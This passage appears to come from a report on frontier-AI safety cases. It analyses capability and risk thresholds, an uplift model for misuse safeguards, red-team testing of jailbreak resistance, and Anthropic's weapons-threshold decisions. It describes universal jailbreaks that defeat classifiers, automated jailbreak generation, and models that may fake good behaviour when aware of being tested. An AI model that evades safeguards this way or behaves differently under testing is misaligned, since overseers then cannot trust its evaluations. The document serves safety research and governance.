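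The team also finds a gap in the safety case, which assumed that a person would carry out the attack with the model's help. With the new tool, the model can do most of the work by itself.

The developer blocks long unattended runs for most customers while it investigates. It then tests the model with the new tool on 1,000 fresh exercises of similar difficulty, and the model solves 440. The confidence interval now runs from 41% to 47%, so the developer concludes that the model has crossed the capability threshold, which means the inability argument has failed.

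Whether the model also exceeds the risk threshold depends on how attackers would use it. Suppose they make 10 serious attempts a year, and the model without safeguards would raise the chance of success by 4 in 100,000 per attempt. The added risk is then

10 × 4/100,000 = 4 in 10,000 per year

If the developer accepts a risk of at most 1 in 10,000, this is four times the limit. Safeguards that block the model's help in more than 75% of attempts would bring the risk below the limit, and blocking 90% would reduce it to 0.4 in 10,000. The developer can therefore keep the model available if it can show that its safeguards exceed 75%. The revised case needs a new indicator for the share of attempts blocked.

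It also needs an indicator for the number of attempts. If the new tool makes attacks so easy that attackers try 40 times a year, safeguards that work 90% of the time would leave an added risk of at least 1.6 in 10,000. The model would then exceed the risk threshold, even though neither its score nor its safeguards had changed.

### Revising the evidence, the argument or the threshold

A developer can update a safety case with new evidence alone if the rest of the argument still holds. If the developer in the example had trained a new version that scored 20% on the same exercises with the same tools, the developer could have replaced the old result and kept the argument. But after the score of 44%, it had to change the argument to rely on safeguards instead of the model's inability.

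Traditionally, engineers did not expect to revise the argument often. Denney, Menzies and Pai (2023) write in *Dynamic Assurance Cases* that, on the traditional view, an argument that needs updating after the system enters service was invalid to begin with. This seems right about the gap in the example, because the developer could have considered attacks by the model itself before release. It is less fair to the forecast, which may have been reasonable at the time. A reviewer should find out which sort of error forced an update. If a company keeps discovering gaps it could have seen earlier, it needs better reviews before release as well as quicker updates afterwards.

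The developer may have to lower its capability threshold from 40% to 30% if a new study finds that models scoring 30% already help non-experts too much. This correction keeps the accepted risk at 1 in 10,000. Raising the accepted risk to 4 in 10,000 would be a different kind of change.

Frequent updates give a company many chances to raise the accepted risk without anyone noticing. Lee and colleagues propose a registry that stores verified versions of each safety case, so oversight bodies can trace the changes. The company could also require separate approval for any change to the accepted risk, so it can't pass as a routine update of test results.

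### Criticism from safety engineers

Updates after release can't fully make up for a safety case that came too late to influence how the developer built the model. Feakins and colleagues think this delay is a common fault in the work on frontier AI. One of them, Ibrahim Habli, had earlier written *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* with Ewen Denney and Ganesh Pai. That paper uses an aviation example to describe how engineers can keep a safety case in use throughout a system's life.

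Once a model is ready for release, it is expensive to remove dangerous material from its training data or to reconsider a design that makes its reasoning harder for people to follow. Feakins and colleagues also criticise AISI researchers for proposing separate safety cases for stages such as pre-training, because decisions at one stage affect the risks at the next.

Another objection to the cyber template by Goemans and colleagues is that it bases its claim that the model poses no risk of novel attacks directly on evidence, without arguing why that evidence is enough. This makes the case harder to update. If a developer never wrote down why it expects to detect new attacks in time, it will find it hard to tell whether faster attacks undermine the claim.

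Feakins and colleagues want developers to base the safety case on a risk assessment. The developer first describes the system and identifies the ways it could cause harm. It removes those hazards if it can, and otherwise makes the harm less likely or less severe. It then documents the residual risk, and a named "risk owner" decides whether to accept it. The developer also keeps a hazard log, which records each hazard and what has been done about it.

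They illustrate this with a model that could help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The model learned the relevant facts from its training data, which is too large for the developer to remove them all. The developer therefore trains the model on human feedback to refuse harmful requests. Since this works imperfectly, the developer adds deliberative alignment, which teaches the model to reason about safety rules before it answers. The risk owner then decides whether to accept the remaining risks, including side effects such as a greater tendency to flatter users.

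The top claim of the resulting safety case is that the system does not lead to catastrophic impact. One branch deals with weapons, and another with deceptive alignment, in which a model only pretends to share its developers' aims. Each branch covers controls during development, at deployment and afterwards.

The papers that Feakins and colleagues criticise already answer part of their objection. Buhl and colleagues set out lifecycle stages, and Clymer and colleagues, who focus on deployment, say that developers could adapt their framework to decisions about whether to continue training. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge both points but find the treatment too brief, so their disagreement with Buhl and colleagues is mainly about how much detail is enough.

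As Lee and colleagues note, AI developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training, so they can't plan specific controls for all of them in advance. Aircraft designers mostly don't face this difficulty. AI developers can still decide before training which tests to run during it and what results would make them stop, as OpenAI has begun to do with its training runs.

The alternative is itself only a sketch that covers two of many possible hazards and takes its evidence from published research rather than from one real model. Feakins and colleagues also expect that many of the quantitative methods used in other industries will work poorly for frontier AI, and they leave industry standards to future work. Their hazard log would still be useful for updates. If an indicator showed after release that a model knew more about pathogens than the developer had claimed, the team could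 look up which data it had filtered and which safeguards it had chosen on the assumption that the filtering worked.

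## A safety case for misuse safeguards

If a model has a dangerous ability, its developer can still argue that safeguards keep the risk below the limit. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through such an argument for an imaginary AI assistant. Joshua Clymer also led the 2024 paper that sorted safety arguments into four types. Arguments about safeguards were becoming relevant in practice, since Anthropic activated stronger safeguards for a new model in the same month that the 2025 paper appeared.

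The imaginary developer has already found that the assistant would meaningfully help someone trying to cause large-scale harm if it answered every request, so the developer cannot make an inability argument. It claims instead that the assistant with its safeguards adds no more than a set amount of expected harm, such as a number of deaths per year. This claim uses a numerical risk threshold, which the cyber template by Goemans and colleagues did not have.

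The safety case deals with a narrow threat, a novice with less than $30,000 who spends more than two weeks trying to cause harm in one particular way. The developer also has to show that the assistant doesn't add to the risk by any other route, and Clymer and colleagues support this claim only with expert assessment of capability tests.

### Measuring the effort needed to defeat the safeguards

The developer trains the assistant to refuse harmful requests and checks customers' identities. Separate AI classifiers screen every request and answer. The developer bans users who keep making suspicious requests and pays people who report jailbreaks. It also updates the assistant and the classifiers every 24 hours to block newly discovered jailbreaks.

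To test the safeguards, experts on the threat write a set of harmful requests that covers the steps an attacker would have to take. They keep the requests from the team that builds the safeguards so that the team can't tune the safeguards to the test. Red-teamers then try to get useful answers. Each answer gets a score from 0 to 1, where 1 means it is as helpful as an answer from the unprotected assistant. Each red-teamer's results are plotted as a curve that shows how many requests they got answered and how much time they spent getting past the safeguards.

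Bans need a separate test, because red-teamers who are repeatedly banned produce little data. In the main test, red-teamers keep their accounts, but the developer adds time to their score whenever the system would have banned them. A second team measures how much delay a ban causes. The developer then combines the curves and extends them beyond the range it has tested.

Measuring how much time the safeguards add to an attack is more useful here than measuring the share of requests they block. Blocking 95% of harmful requests achieves little if an attacker can try again, but the developer can compare the added time with the time attackers are willing to spend.

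### The uplift model

The uplift model turns these curves into an estimate of harm. It assumes that an attacker's chance of success grows with the time invested, that the assistant saves time, and that the safeguards use up some or all of the time saved. The inputs and the output are:

| Symbol | Meaning | Source |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | Expected number of attempts (per year) | Expert estimates |
| *T* | Time that attackers invest in an attempt, as a distribution with density *f*<sub>T</sub> | Expert estimates |
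| *D* | Expected damage per successful attempt | Expert estimates |
| *p*<sub>none</sub>(*t*) | Chance of success after time *t* without the assistant | Expert estimates |
| *p*<sub>pre</sub>(*t*) | Chance of success after time *t* with the unprotected assistant | Experts, using capability tests |
| *Q* | Harmful requests a novice makes per unit of time with the unprotected assistant | Experts, using capability tests |
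| *E*(*r*) | Total time needed to get *r* requests past the safeguards, as a distribution | Safeguard tests |
| *U* | **Output:** expected harm per year that the protected assistant adds | Calculated |

The added harm is the difference between the risk with the protected assistant and the risk without any assistant:

*U* = *R*<sub>post</sub> − *R*<sub>none</sub>

*R*<sub>none</sub> = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*<sub>none</sub>(*t*) *f*<sub>T</sub>(*t*) d*t*

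*R*<sub>post</sub> = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*<sub>post</sub>(*t*) *f*<sub>T</sub>(*t*) d*t*

The integrals average the chance of success over attackers who give up at different times. The paper's formula for *R*<sub>none</sub> contains *p*<sub>pre</sub>, which must be a misprint, because the risk without the assistant can't depend on how helpful the assistant is.

The safeguards enter through *p*<sub>post</sub>. An attacker who needs answers to *r* requests would spend *r*/*Q* with the unprotected assistant. The safeguards add *E*(*r*), so the attacker reaches the same chance of success later:

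*p*<sub>post</sub>(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*<sub>pre</sub>(*r*/*Q*)

The developer compares *U* with the risk threshold and releases the assistant only if *U* is lower. This calculation runs in the opposite direction to the earlier one, which started from an accepted risk and worked back to a tolerable uplift.

The model also assumes that the number of attempts per year stays the same, that attempts are independent, and that attackers make the same requests in the same order with or without safeguards. Clymer and colleagues concede that some of their assumptions are false but think a developer can make all of them conservative, so that the model overstates the risk if anything.

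### The calculation with numbers

All numbers in this example are invented. Each year 20 people attempt an attack. Ten give up after 4 months, six after 8 and four after 12. A successful attack kills 1,000 people on average, and the developer accepts at most one additional expected death per year.

An attacker who works for n months with the unprotected assistant has an n² in 100,000 chance of success, so the chance after 4 months is 16 in 100,000. The same progress takes four times as long without the assistant, and three times as long with the protected assistant, because the safeguards add two hours to every hour of useful work.

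| | No assistant | Unprotected assistant | Protected assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success per 100,000 attempts of 4 months | 1 | 16 | 1.8 |
| Success per 100,000 attempts of 8 months | 4 | 64 | 7.1 |
| Success per 100,000 attempts of 12 months | 9 | 144 | 16 |
| Expected deaths per year | 0.70 | 11.2 | 1.24 |
| **Added deaths per year** | – | **10.5** | **0.54** |

Without safeguards, the assistant would exceed the limit more than ten times over. With them, the estimate is about half the limit, so the developer can release the assistant.

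Now suppose that a new jailbreak halves the time needed to get around the safeguards, to one hour per hour of useful work. The added risk rises to 2.1 deaths per year, twice the limit. The estimate crosses the limit when this time falls below about 1.57 hours, so the safeguards can lose only about a fifth of their strength. If getting around them took three hours, it would use up all the time the assistant saves, and the added risk would be zero.

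The added risk depends heavily on whether attackers must make this effort once or repeatedly. AISI found universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of harmful request, in every system it tested. However, the expert time needed to find one for biological misuse rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes this as a rise from minutes to several hours. That is progress, but a single delay of several hours hardly matters to someone who will work for months. In the example, it would leave the added risk close to 10.5 deaths per year. The developer therefore has to show that bans and updates force attackers to repeat the effort many times.

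Anterola and colleagues roughly estimate how effective safeguards against cyberattacks may have to be. They assign each form of access a number for the harm it allows relative to public access through an API (the interface through which other software uses a model). For a model like Claude Mythos Preview, they calculate that safeguards would have to reduce effective access to about 1.5% of the public level to keep the added damage below $1 billion a year. They chose the values for existing kinds of access themselves, without measurements, so they offer the 1.5% as a target for auditors to check. Red-team curves could supply part of the missing evidence.

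### Responding in time after release

The imaginary developer follows three policies. It releases the assistant only if the estimated risk is below the limit. It keeps testing the safeguards after release, because many more people can then look for weaknesses and share them. If it forecasts that the risk will exceed the limit, it corrects the problem within one month, restricting access if necessary.

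*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) supports the first policy. It calls for safeguards and a new test before broad release wherever a model gives material uplift with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The tested model met or approached this level most notably for radiological weapons.

Clymer and colleagues tested whether a one-month response is fast enough by simulating the worst case, in which a universal jailbreak suddenly makes all the safeguards useless. The risk took three months to exceed the limit because attackers still needed time to make use of the assistant. Both periods are only illustrations, because the month is an arbitrary stand-in for a developer's real response time and the three months depend on the chosen inputs.

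The safety case holds only if

time to detect + time to decide + time to fix < time until the risk exceeds the limit

In the worked example, suppose that a jailbreak starts to spread and the estimate rises from 0.54 by 0.01 per day, reaching the limit of one death per year on day 46. The red team finds the jailbreak on day 10 and correctly forecasts the date, which leaves 36 days. But managers take 15 days to decide what to do, and engineers take another 30 to retrain the classifiers and check them. The fix arrives on day 55, nine days after the estimate reached the limit, so the developer breaches its risk threshold even though the monitoring worked.

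With a response time of 45 days, the developer would have had to start responding when the estimate was 0.55, one day after the jailbreak appeared, so earlier detection could hardly have prevented the breach. The developer could have avoided it by restricting access before repairing the safeguards.

Even a fix on day 45 might come too late, because attackers keep the answers they already have. The simulation similarly assumes that someone halfway through an attempt when the jailbreak appears continues from that point. A careful developer would also simulate the period after the fix, and set the deadline for the fix early enough that the risk never exceeds the limit.

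Some attacks leave no time to respond. Clymer and colleagues say that taking a month to respond would be too slow if a jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm within days, and they leave such threats to future work. Cyberattacks may well be among them. GPT-6.2 Astra typically solved AISI's Zero Energy simulation in about 15 hours. Safeguards against an attack that fast have to work from the start, and a promise to repair them within a month adds almost no protection.

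### How well experts can estimate the inputs

Most of the inputs in the table are expert estimates, and the result is proportional to several of them. In the example, 37 attempts per year instead of 20 would push the estimate over the limit even with the same safeguards. A widely shared jailbreak might also attract new attackers, but the simulation assumes a constant number of attempts. The nine risk models in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) instead estimate how AI affects the number of attackers, how often they attack, their chance of success and the harm, though these estimates carry significant uncertainty.

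A randomised trial by the nonprofit Active Site offers some evidence of how good experts are at such estimates. In the trial, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks related to reconstructing a virus. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report forecasts made beforehand by 77 experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions). The median forecast was that 27% of novices with access to language models would complete all three core tasks. Only 5.2% did, compared with 6.6% of those who had just the internet, and the difference was not statistically significant. Virologists were furthest off, with a median forecast of 40%.

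These errors overstated the danger, which would make a safety case too strict. But experts have also underestimated it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that most participants in an earlier survey did not expect AI to match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025. The results of Active Site's trial also apply only to the models of mid-2025.

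Experts in the same survey also estimated residual risk directly. The median expert put the yearly probability of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. This rose to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, and fell back to 0.4% if AI companies also had measures against jailbreaks and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. An AI developer could not credit all of that reduction to its own safeguards, because it doesn't control the screening.

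Forecasts vary widely around such medians. In the survey by Parry and colleagues, the middle half of forecasts for a similar outbreak in 2028 ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. The range narrowed after participants saw the trial results and one another's forecasts, but forecasters can agree and still be wrong. Anterola and colleagues point out that nobody can check estimates for biological attacks against outcomes, because sophisticated modern attacks have practically never happened. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, note that the lack of recent attacks at least sets an upper bound on the risk. That bound is loose, though. If the yearly probability of an attack were constant, 30 years without one would show with 95% confidence only that it was below about 10%.

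Murray and colleagues recommend giving each input as a range and running many simulations with values drawn from these ranges. The developer can then see how often the result exceeds the limit. If a fifth of the simulations in the example had more than 37 attempts per year and the other inputs stayed the same, the chance of a breach would be at least one in five, which a single estimate of 0.54 would not show.

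### Testers who differ from attackers

AISI pointed out in 2024 that a red team's failure is evidence of safety only if the team is capable and has good reasons to try. Clymer and colleagues want red-teamers to be better than the average novice attacker at getting past safeguards and to have at least the same resources. They also want the developer to pay red-teamers well for success. Red-teamers should own no shares in the company, because they could profit from a release that their success might prevent.

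A team can match attackers' average ability and still give a misleading result. Suppose half of the attackers in the example need one hour to get past the safeguards for each hour of useful work, and the other half need three. The average is still two hours, which gave an added risk of 0.54 deaths per year. But the slower half gain nothing from the assistant, so all the added risk comes from the faster half. If every attacker needed only one hour, the added risk would be 2.1 deaths per year. Since half of them do, it is 1.05, which is over the limit. The developer therefore needs to know how widely attackers' abilities vary, and a handful of similar contractors can't show this.

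Human testers may also miss what attackers can do with software. According to the AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work*, its researchers introduced an automated technique in February 2026 that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A time estimate based on manual attempts could be far too high once attackers had such a tool.

The tests should also cover the complete system that customers use. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (2026) studied biology assistants that added a layer of controls to the model provider's own safeguards. Two of the set-ups distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones, but the provider's safeguards accounted for the improvement, and the added controls contributed nothing. The two set-ups may also have blocked as many as 52% and 41% of comparable harmless requests, against a limit of 20%.

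Finally, the assistant has to behave in the tests as it does in normal use. Clymer and colleagues argued in 2025 that models did not appear able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to get through safety testing. Anterola and colleagues report that developers have since noted that their models are increasingly aware of being tested, so a new safety case would need newer evidence.

### Rare disasters and other companies' models

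The expected damage per successful attack (*D*) can depend almost entirely on rare events. If 99 out of 100 successful attacks kill 100 people each and one kills a million, the average is about 10,100 deaths. Experts who overlook the rare case will estimate 100 deaths and understate the risk by a factor of about 100.

A limit on expected harm also treats a rare catastrophe the same as frequent small accidents that kill as many people on average. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates that if AI enabled another 10% of science and engineering undergraduates to make viruses as complex as influenza, the yearly probability of an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist might rise from 0.1% to 0.6%. The report equates this with about 10,000 expected deaths per year, although nearly every year would pass without such an epidemic. People who consider the rare catastrophe worse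 than the small accidents, a judgment built into the Dutch nuclear limit, would want a separate limit on its probability.

Attackers can also choose between models. This brings back the baseline problem of marginal risk, because the uplift model treats any help that attackers already get elsewhere as existing risk. Suppose a competitor in the example offers an equally capable assistant whose safeguards take attackers only one extra hour to get around for each hour of useful work. Attackers will use that assistant, and AI will add 2.1 deaths per year, twice the limit. The first developer's assistant adds none, because nobody has a reason to attack its stronger safeguards. The developer could weaken them to the competitor's level without changing its own risk estimate. A limit on the total harm from all models would prevent this, but no single developer could show that the industry was meeting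 it.

Models with published weights make the problem worse, because users can remove their safeguards. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap persists, a developer's safeguards can keep a new cyber ability from attackers for only about half a year. That delay would still give defenders time to repair their systems.

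### How cautious the estimate should be

Clymer and colleagues call their uplift model a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They think an uncertain model is generally more helpful than none, but warn against relying on a result that is sensitive to the model's details. The method works best when an attacker needs many answers over weeks or months, and when there are few enough routes to harm that a set of test requests can represent them.

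Pessimistic assumptions protect against some of the uncertainty, but if the developer has deliberately overestimated every input, the result can exceed the limit even when the true risk does not. A failed test then means only that the developer cannot rule out a breach. Clymer and colleagues worry that overly conservative tests will raise false alarms and burden companies unnecessarily. A developer can reduce this problem by publishing a best estimate next to the pessimistic one. British nuclear inspectors similarly expect operators to examine both.

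The risk owner whom Feakins and colleagues propose could also demand more work on the safeguards instead of accepting the remaining risk. The rule against red-teamers owning shares in the company would make sense for the risk owner too, but it would be hard to follow because people senior enough to decide on a release usually own shares.

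## Anthropic's weapons thresholds from Claude Opus 4 to Opus 5.5

Anthropic sets its own thresholds, tests its models against them and decides whether to release the models. It also publishes much of its reasoning, so outsiders can follow how its decisions about chemical and biological weapons changed between Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026.

### Why uncertainty triggered safeguards for Claude Opus 4

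In its safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk at an acceptable level. A model reached one of the policy's capability thresholds if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It then needed a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3).

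Before releasing Opus 4, Anthropic ran a trial to measure uplift. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the other groups could also use a Claude model without safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans.

The control group scored 25% on average. People with Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model, scored 42%, and people with Opus 4 scored 63%. Anthropic measured uplift by dividing each group's score by the control group's, which gave 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4. In its analysis, an uplift of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable, and an uplift of 5 or more would add significant risk.

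Opus 4 was below the lower limit, but too close to it for Anthropic to rule out that the model had reached the threshold. This was reasonable because the groups were small. Anthropic reported margins of 13 percentage points for the control and Opus 4 groups and 11 for the Sonnet 4 group. If these are standard deviations and each group had nine people, the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4's uplift is roughly 1.7 to 3.6, which includes 2.8. The interval for Sonnet 4 ends at about 2.5, and Anthropic concluded that the model was below the threshold.

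The trial could hardly have shown that a model was above the threshold. With a control score of 25%, even perfect plans would have given an uplift of 4, below the upper limit of 5. Anthropic also offered a "raw uplift" of 0.8 as an alternative limit, but if that means a gain of 80 percentage points, no model could have reached it either, because the largest possible gain was 75.

The other tests of Opus 4 pointed in different directions:

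| Test | Limit | Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Long virology task 1 | Below 50% rules the threshold out, above 80% rules it in | 83% |
| Long virology task 2 | The same | 72% |
| Virology questions with images | Experts' average of 22.1% | Above the limit, like its predecessor |
| Questions about biological weapons | Matches or beats experts on more than 80% of 33 questions | Beat them on 17 |
| Designing DNA that works and gets past suppliers' screening | Success against several screening methods for at least one pathogen | Never managed both |

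Deloitte's red-teamers found substantially more risk in some parts of the process, but also critical errors that would have stopped many attackers.

*Activating ASL3 Protections* explains that Anthropic's policy requires the stronger protections if a model has reached a threshold, or if Anthropic has not yet determined that the model is sufficiently far below it. Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 had reached the threshold, so it activated the protections. They included classifiers that check requests and answers in real time, a bounty programme for finding jailbreaks, and more than 100 security controls against theft of the model's weights. Anthropic kept the option of removing the protections if it later concluded that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

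Unnecessary protections would use some extra computing and block some questions from legitimate users, but leaving out necessary ones could have contributed to a catastrophe. Anthropic also wanted to practise running the protections before it was sure it needed them.

*Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) examines how well such tests capture the danger that amateurs could make biological weapons. Anthropic was not sure how uplift in a test translates to the real world, and it called written plans a much weaker proxy than practical work. In Active Site's laboratory trial, models from the same period gave novices no significant uplift.

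### What version 3 of the policy changed

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, no longer contains this commitment. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes the commitment and what replaced it.

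Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one for known weapons and one for novel ones. The other two concern misaligned AI systems, which pursue goals their developers did not intend, and the automation of research. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry.

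For known weapons, Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. For novel weapons, it plans to apply protections at least as strong to a wider range of uses. It recommends a stricter standard for the industry, under which a developer would make a strong argument that even well-resourced attackers would not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the model or stealing its weights. Anthropic aspires to follow its industry recommendations but does not commit to doing so unilaterally.

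Anthropic still promises to delay development and deployment if it has a clear lead over its competitors, or if all relevant competitors can make strong arguments that they have contained catastrophic risk. This promise applies only to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as those that cross the threshold for automated AI research. Crossing a weapons threshold therefore no longer obliges the company to pause, although it says it would strongly consider doing so.

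Anthropic justified the change by citing a collective action problem. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the world might be less safe. This is a serious argument against an unconditional promise, but Anthropic also wrote that this situation had not yet arisen, so it gave up the limit before it had to choose between keeping it and falling behind. Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people had relied on the old promises to make important decisions.

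Version 3 also relies more on arguments and less on lists of required controls, which Anthropic had found too rigid for future models. The company began this shift in 2024, when it replaced tests specified in advance with a requirement to argue that a model is sufficiently far from each threshold. It said that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. These changes made the policy more like a safety case in form, although Anthropic's commitment under it became weaker.

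### How much of a Risk Report is a safety case

Under version 3, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, in which it assesses the risk from all its publicly deployed models and some internal ones. The report has most of the parts of a safety case:

| Part | What a Risk Report contains |
|---|---|
| Objective | A rating of the remaining risk and a judgement on whether the benefits justify it, but no fixed limit |
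| Argument | Reasoning for each threat and for the overall risk |
| Evidence | Test results, safeguards and how well they work, with some redactions in the public version |
| Scope | The models and safeguards in place on a stated date, at most 30 days before publication |
| Updates | The next report, or a separate analysis for a significantly more capable model |

The main gap is in the objective. Anthropic describes the risk and then decides whether it is worth taking, rather than setting an acceptable level of risk beforehand.

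*Making sense of the misalignment risk model* observes that the August 2026 report formalises its argument about misalignment, but that its arguments about weapons and automated research are less formal.

Risk Reports have a strength that many safety cases lack, because Anthropic promises to investigate the case that its models are dangerous, as Leveson wanted safety analysts to do. Anthropic must also report where its safeguards differed from the previous description. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the August report disclosed that the classifiers against biological weapons had not run on contractors' chats from May 2025 to April 2026. Contractors are a smaller group than the public, so this gap probably added less risk than a public one would have. But any claim during those eleven months that the classifiers covered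 all use of the models would have been false.

Reviewers have less power than in the nuclear industry. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, approve each report. An outside review is compulsory only if a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out information that readers need to judge the conclusion, or if Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the company's directors, asks for one. Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust had not asked for a review of the August report and recommended that it ask for one next time.

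### The findings for Claude Mythos 5

In June 2026, Anthropic released one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 is available to the public and has extra safeguards for biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5 lacks some of these safeguards, and only a few vetted partners can use it.

In its *System Card* (2026) for the two models, Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1, its threshold for known weapons, though it admitted that it could not be fully confident about this. Mythos 5 scored 77% and 91% on the two virology tasks, and 56% on the virology questions with images, where experts average 22%. Given such results and the model's general strength, Anthropic said it would need compelling evidence to treat Mythos 5 as below the threshold. As with Opus 4, it treated uncertainty as a reason for caution.

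A model crosses CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons, if it would let a well-resourced team take such a weapon from design to use without recruiting one of the few world-leading specialists this currently requires. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 did not cross this threshold but was close to it.

The strongest evidence that it had crossed the threshold came from a peaceful exercise. Six biologists with doctorates, each paired with an expert on language models, had 16 hours to design a way to protect rice from an imaginary engineered fungus. Three of the biologists were plant disease specialists, and the other three were general microbiologists. Two of the generalist teams produced better plans than all three specialist teams. Graders estimated that such plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

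Anthropic took this as a sign that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. With six teams, though, chance could easily have produced the ranking, since generalist teams would take the top two places one time in five if specialist knowledge made no difference. All six teams also had the model, so the exercise can't measure the specialists' advantage without it.

Mythos 5 also did well on two tests that Anthropic ran with the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics, using unpublished data that the model could not have seen in training. In one, it predicted the properties of RNA sequences and designed new ones. Its average score on both parts was above the 75th percentile of 57 skilled human participants, and its prediction score was above the 90th. In the other, it predicted which variants of a harmless virus shell would assemble correctly. Unlike earlier Claude models, it did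 no worse when given misleading training data.

In a separate trial, five teams of three used the model to plan a biological catastrophe. Non-experts reported moderate to high uplift at most steps, but every plan had critical gaps.

### The argument about novel weapons and its weakest step

Anthropic's argument that Mythos 5 had not crossed the CB-2 threshold runs roughly as follows:

1. To cross the threshold, the model must be able to replace a world-leading specialist.
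2. Such a specialist contributes original ideas and sound judgement as well as knowledge.
3. In the trials, Mythos 5 mostly recombined published ideas. It also carried out plans whose flaws it had already noticed, and it underestimated how errors add up over many steps.
4. Mythos 5 therefore can't replace the specialist.

Anthropic gave two further reasons for caution about the high scores: AI systems often do worse in real work than in tests, and getting the best out of a model takes skill with both science and language models.

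The last step is the weakest, because a team might be able to make up for the model's faults. Anthropic's policy describes a team with millions of dollars and the support of people with recent doctorates from top universities. Such a team could check the model's calculations, reject its bad plans and hire someone who knows how to prompt it. Anthropic expected that better prompting and software would probably reduce some of the faults, such as invented citations and forgotten instructions. It also thought the model might already be able to replace world-class experts in a few areas. The trials of the model's weaknesses only partly show whether a team using the model would still need the specialist.

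Anthropic also could not build and test the biological designs, so it did not know whether they would work. It cites this along with the model's weaknesses to explain why Mythos 5 falls short of CB-2. But untested designs could turn out better or worse than they look, so the missing tests are not evidence that the model is below the threshold.

Anthropic's rule for Opus 4 required the stronger protections unless a model was sufficiently far below a threshold, which would be hard to argue for a model near it. For Mythos 5, Anthropic instead made its best judgement of which side of the threshold the model was on.

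The practical difference was smaller than this suggests, because Anthropic gave Fable 5 new classifiers that restrict advanced biological research, which is roughly what it would have done if it had found that the model crossed CB-2.

The finding mattered more for protection against theft. If Anthropic had judged the threshold crossed, it would have had to discuss in its next Risk Report whether it met its recommendation for the industry, which calls for security against well-resourced attackers. Anthropic thought a highly sophisticated state attacker could have a significant chance of obtaining the unprotected model with a determined attempt, but it did not believe such attackers were prioritising this. It rated the risk of a catastrophe from novel weapons as low, but higher than for any earlier model and very uncertain.

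### Later models

Anthropic reached the same two findings for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, treating it as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2 capabilities, which concern novel weapons. It reached the same conclusion about CB-2 for Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September, and reached both findings for Opus 5.5 later that month. Anthropic also treated the smaller Claude Sonnet 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities and released it with the same protections against chemical and biological misuse as Opus 5.

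MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside assessment of the evidence on Mythos 5.1, highlights Anthropic's dependence on labour-intensive evaluations. Exercises like the one with the rice fungus take time to organise and involve few people, so they are hard to repeat for every model. The review also found no automated CB-2 test newer than one in the May 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.8. If a series of models is close to a threshold and the automated tests stay the same, the most informative evidence will come from small trials whose results could easily be due to chance.

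### The misalignment ratings

Anthropic rates the risk of misalignment in words. In a pilot report on Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) assessed the risk that the model's misaligned actions could lead to a catastrophe. It published the report with reviews by an internal team and by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In February 2026, Anthropic published a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. It had concluded that the model did not cross the threshold that requires such an analysis, but wrote the report anyway because the threshold was becoming harder to rule out and its assessments were more subjective than it would have liked.

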